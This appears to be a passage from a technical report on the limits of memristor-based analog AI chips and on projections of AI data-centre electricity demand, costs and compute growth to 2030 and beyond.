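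The result is more relevant to wireless networks and scientific computing than to running AI models, which mostly multiply matrices at low precision. The comparison is at a precision equivalent to 32 bits, where GPUs are far less efficient than at 4 or 8 bits. A crossbar that needs hundreds of operations to produce a precise answer would lose much of its advantage if the task needed only 4 bits.

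### Variation between devices

The same voltage pulse changes the conductance of different memristors by different amounts, so chips write each cell in steps. They apply a small pulse, read the conductance and repeat until it is close enough to the target. On NeuRRAM this took an average of 8.5 pulses per cell and brought 99 percent of cells to within 1 microsiemens of the target, on a scale that went up to 40 microsiemens.

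The conductance of many cells then drifted away from the target, mostly within a second. Their typical error was 2.8 microsiemens. Wan and colleagues checked the cells and rewrote the inaccurate ones, which took more time with each round. After three rounds, the error had fallen to 2 microsiemens, or 5 percent of the scale.

A second remedy is to train the network to tolerate the errors. Wan and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training in software, which raised accuracy on the photograph test from 25 percent to 86 percent. The noise spreads the network's calculations over many weights, so that no single large weight matters too much. This method uses no extra energy when the model runs, but developers have to retrain the model for the chip.

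Using more devices per weight also improves accuracy. IBM's chip can store a weight in one device or spread it over two, and it reserves another two for weights of the opposite sign. Using two raised the accuracy on photographs from 92.23 to 92.81 percent. Some designers store only one bit in each device. Le Gallo and colleagues note that this is very accurate, but it takes several devices per weight and sometimes limits the chip to reading four rows at a time.

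Memristors in complete chips can be less precise than laboratory records suggest. In 2023, TetraMem, which develops memristor chips and worked on the SK hynix design, reported devices with thousands of conductance levels, equivalent to more than 10 bits per device. The complete SK hynix chip uses 2 bits per device.

### Drift over time

The conductance of phase-change memory falls slowly after writing, according to the formula

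G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν sets the speed of the drift. If t₀ is one second and ν is 0.05, the conductance falls to 57 percent of its original value in a day.

If every device drifted at the same speed, the chip could multiply its results by 1/0.57. IBM's chip can make this kind of correction for each crossbar, which takes very little energy. But ν varies between devices. After a day, a device with a ν of 0.04 would have 63 percent of its original conductance and one with a ν of 0.06 would have 51 percent. Multiplying both by 1/0.57 would leave the first about 12 percent too high and the second about 11 percent too low. Rewriting the weights removes these errors, but it takes time and wears the devices.

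### Wire resistance

Wires inside a crossbar have some resistance, so memristors far from the edge receive less voltage than they should. Zuo and colleagues estimate the resistance between neighbouring cells at 1.73 ohms. Suppose that every memristor in a column has a conductance of 10 microsiemens and receives 0.2 volts, so that it passes 2 microamps. The currents add up along the wire, and the voltage lost between the two ends of a column with n rows is about

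½ n² × 1.73 ohms × 2 microamps

| Rows | Voltage lost | Share of the 0.2 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8 mV | 1% |
| 64 | 7 mV | 4% |
| 128 | 28 mV | 14% |
| 256 | 113 mV | 57% |

The formula overstates the loss in the last row, because the currents would shrink as the voltage dropped. But it shows why designers can't simply build bigger crossbars to spread the energy for conversion over more multiplications. Memristors with lower conductance would reduce the loss but give a weaker signal.

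The problem also grows when several crossbars run at once from the same supply. On NeuRRAM, running three in parallel instead of one after another raised the typical error of one layer from 0.318 to 0.383. A network that ran this way scored 83.67 percent on the photographs, compared with 87.03 percent in software with 4-bit weights.

Wan and colleagues recovered about two percentage points by writing one layer at a time onto the chip, measuring its outputs and retraining the remaining layers in software to compensate. This works without rewriting any memristors, but each chip would need its own measurements and retraining, which would be laborious for a product sold in millions. IBM's team avoided such tuning by calibrating each chip's converters once, whatever network the chip runs.

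### Why training is harder than running a model

Training changes the weights at every step, and memristors are slow to write. Writing a NeuRRAM cell would take about 56 microseconds even with all the control circuits on the chip. Rewriting a 256 × 256 crossbar one cell at a time would take 3.7 seconds. Multiplying an input by the weights stored in that crossbar takes 2.1 microseconds, so one rewrite would take as long as about 1.7 million multiplications.

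Large batches would make this delay less of a problem. If each copy of the model processed a million tokens between updates, with three passes through the crossbar per token, the multiplications would take about 6 seconds and the writing another 3.7. Chips with more converters could also write many cells in parallel, but the extra converters would take up area.

Wear is harder to avoid. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run has 1.8 million steps, so at 8.5 pulses per update, every memristor would receive about 15 million pulses. *Fusion of memristor and digital compute-in-memory processing for energy-efficient edge computing* (Wen, Hung and colleagues, 2024) states that most memristor-based designs do not support training because the devices withstand too few writes.

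Training also needs more precision than the devices offer. A single step may change a weight by only 0.1 percent of its range, but the levels of a 4-bit memristor are nearly 7 percent apart, so the device could not store the change. A system could keep an accurate copy of each weight in ordinary memory, add up the small changes there and rewrite the memristor only when they amounted to a full level. That would greatly reduce wear, but it would bring back much of the data movement that crossbars are supposed to avoid. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports that better devices alone don't meet the precision requirements of training, and describes a remedy in the circuit design.

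### Language models and attention

IBM's team tested its chip on two language tasks. One network, with 1.3 million weights, predicted the next character in a text. Its score, in bits per character, is the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the network's predictions, so lower is better. The software version scored 1.336, and the chip's score was less than 0.1 higher. A difference of 0.1 means the correct character gets about 7 percent less probability on average. The second network wrote captions for images and used all 64 crossbars. Its captions matched human ones about as well as the software version's did.

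Both networks were LSTMs, an older design that processes text with a fixed set of weights. Current language models also use attention, in which each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model compares each new token with the keys of all the earlier ones, and the results determine how much of each value it uses.

A crossbar is well suited to computing the keys and values because the weights that produce them are fixed. But every token adds new keys and values, and a crossbar could multiply by them only after writing them into its memristors. In each of GPT-3's 96 layers, a token's key and value each contain 12,288 numbers, so every token adds about 2.4 million numbers. With two memristors per number and 56 microseconds per memristor, writing them one at a time would take more than four minutes per token. Even 10,000 circuits writing in parallel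 would take 26 milliseconds per token.

A more practical design would keep attention in SRAM or ordinary digital circuits and use memristors only for the fixed weights. How much this saves depends on the length of the text. In a layer of width d, the fixed weights take about 24d² operations per token, and attention to n earlier tokens takes about 4nd. The ratio of attention to the rest is therefore

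4nd / 24d² = n/(6d)

In a model as wide as GPT-3, attention adds 3 percent to the arithmetic after 2,000 tokens. After about 74,000 tokens, it takes as many operations as all the fixed weights. If every operation used the same energy, crossbars could save at most half the total energy at that length, even if they used none themselves. Newer models need less data for attention, but they work with much longer texts.

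### What a data centre would save

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPUs use about 40 percent of the electricity in AI data centres. The estimate is for sites running at full load and relies mainly on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. Servers draw 1.53 watts for each watt that their GPUs use. Network switches and management computers raise the total by 14 percent, and cooling, lighting and power losses raise that total by another 40 percent. The whole site therefore draws 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts for each watt used by the GPUs.

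| Use | Watts per watt of GPU power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.00 | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers | 0.53 | 22% |
| Network switches and management computers | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 0.70 | 29% |

If memristors did the GPUs' work with a tenth of the energy and nothing else changed, the site would draw 0.1 + 1.44 = 1.54 watts for each watt the GPUs use now, instead of 2.44. This would cut its total power use by a factor of only about 1.6.

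However, a chip that gives off less heat also needs less cooling. If cooling and power losses fell in proportion to the power of the computing equipment, the factor of 1.4 would apply to the smaller total. The site would then draw (0.1 + 0.74) × 1.4 = 1.18 watts, a 2.1-fold reduction.

| Reduction in GPU energy | Saving if nothing else changes | Saving if cooling and power losses also shrink |
|---|---|---|
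| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 5× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| GPUs use no energy | 1.7× | 2.3× |

The true saving would probably fall between the two columns, because lighting and some other loads do not depend on the chips. It would be smaller if memristors replaced only part of a GPU's work. For example, if memristors handled the tasks that use 80 percent of a GPU's energy and needed only a tenth as much energy for them, the GPU's energy use would fall 3.6-fold and the whole site's would fall 1.7-fold at most.

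The estimate also depends on the type of data centre. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie estimates that GPUs use 50 to 60 percent of the electricity in the large data centres that cloud companies run. A tenfold reduction in the GPUs' use would therefore cut the total by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, even without any savings on cooling.

Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the major AI developers already use efficient buildings, so further savings must come from better chips, better models and fuller use of the equipment. The breakdown only partly supports this, because at full load cooling and power losses still take more than a quarter of the electricity, and the servers' other parts take nearly as much. Designers would have to reduce these as well to save much more than half the total.

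### Capacity, products and rivals

Memristor chips would need far more capacity to run large language models. IBM's chip holds 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres. At that density, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take about 42,000 chips, or 6 square metres of silicon. *PROTEUS* (Zheng, Bavani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer digital chip with 4 megabits of RRAM on 18 square millimetres, enough for about a million 4-bit weights. Le Gallo and colleagues say that memristor chips need denser memory to compete, perhaps in several stacked layers.

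3D XPoint shows how hard it is to sell a new kind of memory. Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 as a product between DRAM and flash in speed and price. It used phase-change materials, but only to store data. Micron abandoned it in 2021 and Intel in 2022. Large sales would have helped to fund the factories and build the experience that memristor AI chips also need.

Other forms of in-memory computing are about as efficient as analog memristor chips. *MIX-ACIM*, an analog test chip in ordinary 28-nanometre CMOS, does 41 × 10¹² operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and weights. That equals the best result of Khwa and colleagues. *CENTAUR* combines RRAM with a form of DRAM on the same chip. It reaches 38.5 × 10¹² operations per joule and avoids analog errors because its arithmetic is digital.

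SRAM can also handle attention, because it is fast to write and does not wear out. *A multicore programmable variable-precision near-memory accelerator* reports 6.3 to 101.4 trillion operations per joule on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The accelerator's arithmetic circuits sit next to SRAM. They work at several precisions, which helps explain the wide range.

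The lasting advantage of memristors over SRAM in small devices is that they keep their data without power. Khwa and colleagues' processor can wake up and respond in 0.37 milliseconds because it doesn't have to reload all its weights first. This suits a microphone or sensor that spends most of its time switched off. A fully analog circuit could be simpler still. University of Michigan Engineering's *Memristor demonstrates use in fully analog hardware-based neural network* (2026) describes one that uses bismuth selenide memristors to balance a lever with a propeller.

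The first products are aimed at the same market. In May 2026, TetraMem announced that a 22-nanometre memristor chip for voice, wearable devices and sensors had passed its first tests. The company planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of the year so that other manufacturers could try the chip.

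## Electricity supply and the pace of AI compute growth

AI companies add computing capacity much faster than chips become more efficient, so they need more electricity every year. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026.

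### Most of the growth comes from power

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts (GW). At peak demand, New York State uses about 31 GW and the Netherlands 19 GW. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to include servers, networks and cooling. Actual use is lower, because new chips take time to install and few run at full power all day.

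Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled every ten months, by Epoch AI's count. In yearly terms:

computing capacity: 2^(12/7) = 3.3-fold

power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3-fold

Dividing the growth in capacity by the growth in power gives a factor of 1.43, which is a 43 percent annual improvement in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for 70 percent of the growth in capacity.

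The 43 percent is close to the 40 percent trend for leading chips, but this is weak confirmation. Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of typical chips, so the two figures would partly agree anyway. The trend also rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the uncertain figures in simulations, annual growth in capacity ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

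A comparison of training clusters avoids this problem and gives a similar result. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on AI scaling, compares the 24,000 A100 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer cluster can do about 160 times as many 16-bit operations per second. The chips' rated power rises 56-fold, from about 10 megawatts to 540, while their efficiency rises 2.8-fold. Power therefore accounts for about four fifths of the growth.

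The largest AI data center by power capacity in November 2026 is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is listed at 946 megawatts but has about a third more computing capacity than the New Carlisle site because its chips are more efficient.

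The largest sites may not keep doubling in power capacity every ten months. At that rate, the largest would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest one under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by then. Epoch AI lists only sites where building has begun, so a larger one could still appear. But Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also expect growth to slow, because preparing to scale up takes longer and longer.

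### Projections to 2030

The identity from the start of the report (operations = power × FLOP/J × time) turns these trends into a projection. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the world's total soon grows at the same rate. With efficiency up 40 percent a year, power has to grow by a factor of

2.5 / 1.4 = 1.79

a year. Five years of that is an 18-fold increase, which takes 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 550 GW at the end of 2030. The table shows what happens if efficiency improves more slowly or if power stops growing at some level.

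| Assumption | Growth in compute, 2025 to 2030 | Power at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency 40% | 98× | 550 GW |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency 25% | 98× | 960 GW |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency frozen | 98× | 2,900 GW |
| Power stops at 300 GW, efficiency grows 40% | 54× | 300 GW |
| Power stops at 100 GW, efficiency grows 40% | 18× | 100 GW |
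| Power stays at 30 GW, efficiency grows 40% | 5.4× | 30 GW |

The United States uses electricity at an average rate of about 500 GW, and the world at about 3,500 GW. On the current trend, AI data centres running at full power in 2030 would need more electricity than the whole US uses now, or about 16 percent of the world's total. If efficiency did not improve, they would need more than 80 percent.

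Once the electricity supply stops growing, operators can add computing capacity only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Growth then falls from 150 percent a year to 40 percent at most, and the doubling time rises from nine months to at least two years.

AI's power use can't keep growing 1.79-fold a year for long. At that rate, by early 2034 AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. But chips probably won't reach the efficiency ceiling of conventional CMOS until the 2040s.

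Published forecasts are somewhat lower than 550 GW. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, quotes an estimate by the research organisation RAND that AI data centres may need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The same report gives a total of 21 GW for 2025. These figures imply that demand grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 a year, nearly the same as in the projection here, so most of the difference comes from the lower starting point.

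Forecasts for the US assume much slower growth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres of all kinds will use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, or an average of 34 to 60 GW. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by 2030, compared with the 120 GW that all of US industry averaged in 2025. If the US had half of the worldwide 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would need to grow 46 percent a year to reach 100 GW. At the worldwide trend of 79 percent, it would have about 270 GW by the end of 2030.

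### Can the US supply enough electricity?

US power generation has hardly grown in decades. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that this is because Americans didn't want more electricity, and disputes the view, common in AI, that the country can no longer build power plants. If supply had failed to keep up with demand, prices would have risen, but they have stayed roughly flat after inflation for twenty years. Epoch AI concludes that the US could supply 100 GW for AI by 2030, about a tenth of its peak capacity. The table lists the main sources in this estimate.

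| Source | Potential by 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | More than 200 GW from two manufacturers | They sell worldwide, and AI is only one of the buyers |
| Solar panels | 200 GW of panels, worth about 40 GW to data centres | No output at night, and slow grid connections |
| Spare capacity on the grid | 76 GW | Data centres must cut their use when demand peaks |

The US provides 20 to 40 percent of the turbine makers' revenue. A similar share of 200 GW would be 40 to 80 GW, of which grid planners would expect only about 80 percent, or 32 to 64 GW, to be available when demand peaks. Gas and solar together would then add 72 to 104 GW for all customers, unless manufacturers expand further or AI companies outbid other buyers. The case for 100 GW of AI therefore depends a good deal on spare grid capacity.

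Grids have spare capacity because companies build them for the few hours of highest demand, such as during heatwaves, when more people use air conditioning. One study that Epoch AI cites found that data centres could use 76 GW of this capacity if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours a year. A 1 percent cut would free 126 GW. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried them on anything like this scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that the study may be too optimistic. Technology companies have also resisted a plan by PJM, the largest US grid operator, that could have made such cuts compulsory.

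The speed of adding electricity supply is a bigger problem than the total amount needed. A solar farm can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, and a large gas turbine takes three to four years from order to operation. Smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months but can cost over 50 percent more. Ostrovsky reports that the lack of grid connections has held back AI companies and that many now generate their own power from gas. The company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. Afterwards, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods of Memphis.

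Companies accept the higher price because electricity is a small part of their costs. New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost about $35 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. Spread over five years, that is $7 billion a year. Running at full power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost another $960 million a year, or 12 percent of the combined annual cost. If the price of electricity tripled, that combined cost would rise by only 24 percent. A month's delay would waste about $580 million worth of the equipment's life, seven times the monthly electricity bill.

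Electricity prices matter more to other customers. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76 percent higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. If households blame AI for their bills, local opposition could delay new sites even where companies can afford the power.

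*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, is more pessimistic, arguing that power could limit American innovation. It points out that AI training resembles an industrial process that runs without pause for weeks, so sustained output matters, not peak speed.

Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay construction by months, not years. That is plausible for 100 GW in the US, given how much companies can pay, but not for 550 GW worldwide. On that path, AI would have to add 240 GW in 2030 alone. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to produce a total of about 54 GW a year by 2028. The third, Mitsubishi, is doubling its output, and the three together have about 85 percent of the market. Even if all their turbines went to AI, they would supply well under half of the 240 GW.

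### Chips and money

Power would be the main obstacle only if companies could get the chips and the money, and for now chips are scarce too. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how fast token supply and demand are growing. For a model of fixed size, more and better chips let the world generate about 3.4 times as many tokens each year as the year before. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, though the evidence, such as Google's token counts, is rough. A shortage raises the price of computing, which makes it easier for computing providers to afford expensive electricity.

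The energy needed to generate a token depends heavily on the length of the request. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second when requests are short, but only 500 million with the long inputs typical of AI agents. These chips and the data centres around them need roughly 10 GW, so a token takes about 0.5 joules with short requests and 20 with long ones. A shift from chatbots to agents can therefore increase electricity use even if the number of tokens stays the same.

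A shortage of money may stop the trend before a shortage of electricity does. Epoch AI uses a figure of $30 billion to build and equip 1 GW of data centres, close to the cost of New Carlisle. The table applies this figure to the projection.

| Year | Power at year end | Added during the year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 GW | 24 GW | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | 96 GW | 42 GW | $1.3 trillion |
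| 2028 | 171 GW | 75 GW | $2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | 305 GW | 134 GW | $4.0 trillion |
| 2030 | 545 GW | 240 GW | $7.2 trillion |

The first row agrees reasonably well with actual spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world economic output. This investment already takes most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. By 2030, the trend would require 6 or 7 percent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

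If investment levelled off at $1 trillion a year from 2027, AI's power demand would grow by about 33 GW a year and reach about 190 GW at the end of 2030. Each year's chips would still be more efficient than the last, so total compute would grow about 24-fold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030 if operators kept their old chips running. That is a quarter of the growth on the current trend. Compute would grow by about 50 percent in 2030.

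The leading developers can postpone the effect by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the computing capacity in operation. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

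### How much more power could AI use?

Forecasts beyond 2030 depend on how much energy people could eventually capture. Forethought estimates that AI's use of energy could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. It multiplies two factors:

- *AI's share of electricity.* AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate in early 2025. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent.
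- *Total energy.* Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold.

Together they allow a 300,000-fold increase. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

At full power, AI's 30 GW at the end of 2025 would already use nearly 0.9 percent of the world's electricity, so reaching 10 to 30 percent would be only a 12-fold to 35-fold increase.

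The factor of 3,000 also looks too high given the performance of today's solar farms. By Epoch AI's figures, panels with a peak output of 1 GW take up about 30 square kilometres and can reliably power about 0.2 GW of data centres. At that rate, covering all the land on Earth would supply about 1 million GW, or 280 times the world's present electricity supply. AI's energy use could then grow by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, rather than five. Denser or floating panels could raise this limit, but covering all the land is unrealistic.

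A large supply also lasts a surprisingly short time if demand keeps growing 1.79-fold a year, as the table shows.

| Supply | Average power | When AI would need all of it |
|---|---|---|
| US electricity today | 500 GW | late 2030 |
| World electricity today | 3,500 GW | early 2034 |
| Solar farms on the sunniest 1.5 million square kilometres of the US | 10,000 GW | end of 2035 |
| Solar farms on all the land on Earth | 1 million GW | about 2044 |

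Growth in power will therefore have to slow within about ten years, however much more power could physically be generated. But slower growth could continue much longer. At 10 percent a year, it would take about 60 years to go from the world's present electricity supply to the output of solar farms covering all land.

### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where sunlight is stronger and almost continuous. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would link solar-powered satellites carrying its TPUs. That same month, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an H100 on board. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

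Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would need to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply 1 GW, compared with about 150 square kilometres on the ground.

Cooling is harder, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, and a surface at temperature T radiates at most

σT⁴

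per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin that is 460 watts. A panel radiating from both sides would need at least 1.1 square kilometres to shed 1 GW, and somewhat more in practice, since it also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. Radiators of that size are a serious engineering problem, but they would be smaller than the solar panels.

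The cost of launching all this is the main obstacle. If a complete satellite weighed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it used, a 1-GW data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes, several times as much as the whole world launched in 2025. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the lowest price available, the launches would cost $15 billion. Five years of electricity for the same data centre on the ground would cost $4.4 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch prices would have to fall below about $440 per kilogram for the saving on electricity to cover them. Repairs would also be difficult, so failed chips would probably not be replaced.

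Data centers in orbit could still appeal to companies that cannot get a grid connection or permission to build on the ground, but orbit would not make the chips more efficient. Cooling the radiator from 300 to 150 kelvin would halve the Landauer limit, but each watt of heat would need 16 times the radiator area. The larger radiator would not be worthwhile for chips that use many thousands of times the limit.

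### Compute and algorithms

Slower growth in compute matters less if better algorithms can make up for it. Halving the operations needed to reach the same result has the same effect on a training run as doubling the number of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of AI models into a single scale of ability and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, and with training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, algorithms would account for 56 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

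Other estimates are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their training compute were usually too high.

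That is a small amount for a modern data centre. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which would do 10²⁶ FLOP in five and a half days at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. At least for these models, the electricity supply did not limit the final training run.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that such small runs undermine plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters. A reply points out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models but not all of them, so the strongest ones may have used more.

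Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run used less than a quarter of the research compute at each of three developers, including OpenAI. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Epoch AI describes evidence that some improvements help little, or even do harm, until developers apply them at large scale. The transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, but researchers with little compute might have overlooked it. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours even though US export controls limited its access to the best chips.

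Faster programming doesn't remove this constraint either. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

### What a slowdown would mean for AI

Several forecasts have compute growth slowing in the late 2020s. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow more slowly after 2028 and that developers will run short of natural text to train on. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' compute growth to slow within a few years, as they run out of room to increase their share of the world's chips. Longer training runs can't make up much of the difference, since Epoch AI expects their length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year until 2030.

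The effect on AI depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Suppose that power stops growing, so that compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows at

ln 1.4 / ln 2.5 = 0.37

or 37 percent of its former rate. If algorithms provide a share a of all progress and are unaffected, the new speed of progress is a + 0.37 × (1 − a). If they slow down as much as compute does, all progress falls to 37 percent.

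| Share of progress from algorithms | Speed of progress if algorithms are unaffected | Speed if algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 72% | 37% |
| 60% | 75% | 37% |
| 80% | 87% | 37% |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model closer to the last column. They study the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, so less spending slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

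One assumption of the model is that AI systems will not improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. Anyone who expects AI to take over most AI research soon would therefore reject the last column. But if experiments remain the bottleneck, even a very capable AI doing the research would have to wait for compute, and the right answer would be somewhere between the two columns.

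Chips might also improve more slowly. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so if AI companies stopped increasing their spending, the money for better chips would stop growing too. If efficiency then improved by only 20 percent a year and power stayed constant, compute would grow at a fifth of its present rate on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would keep adding chips for years and could train new models with the compute they already had. Forethought estimates that better software could eventually have the same effect as about 12 orders of magnitude more compute, twice as many as it expects from chips. The estimate compares a human's lifetime of learning, about 10²⁴ FLOP, with a future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. Matching human learning efficiency would save five orders of magnitude, and exceeding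 it might save another four to ten.

Kaplan's figures suggest that developers have already made some of these gains. If a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP is the right starting point, the gap to human learning is two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total room for improvement falls to between six and twelve orders of magnitude. At a sixfold improvement each year, developers would use up that room in about 8 to 15 years. The range is very uncertain because nobody knows how much more efficient than the human brain a learning algorithm could be.
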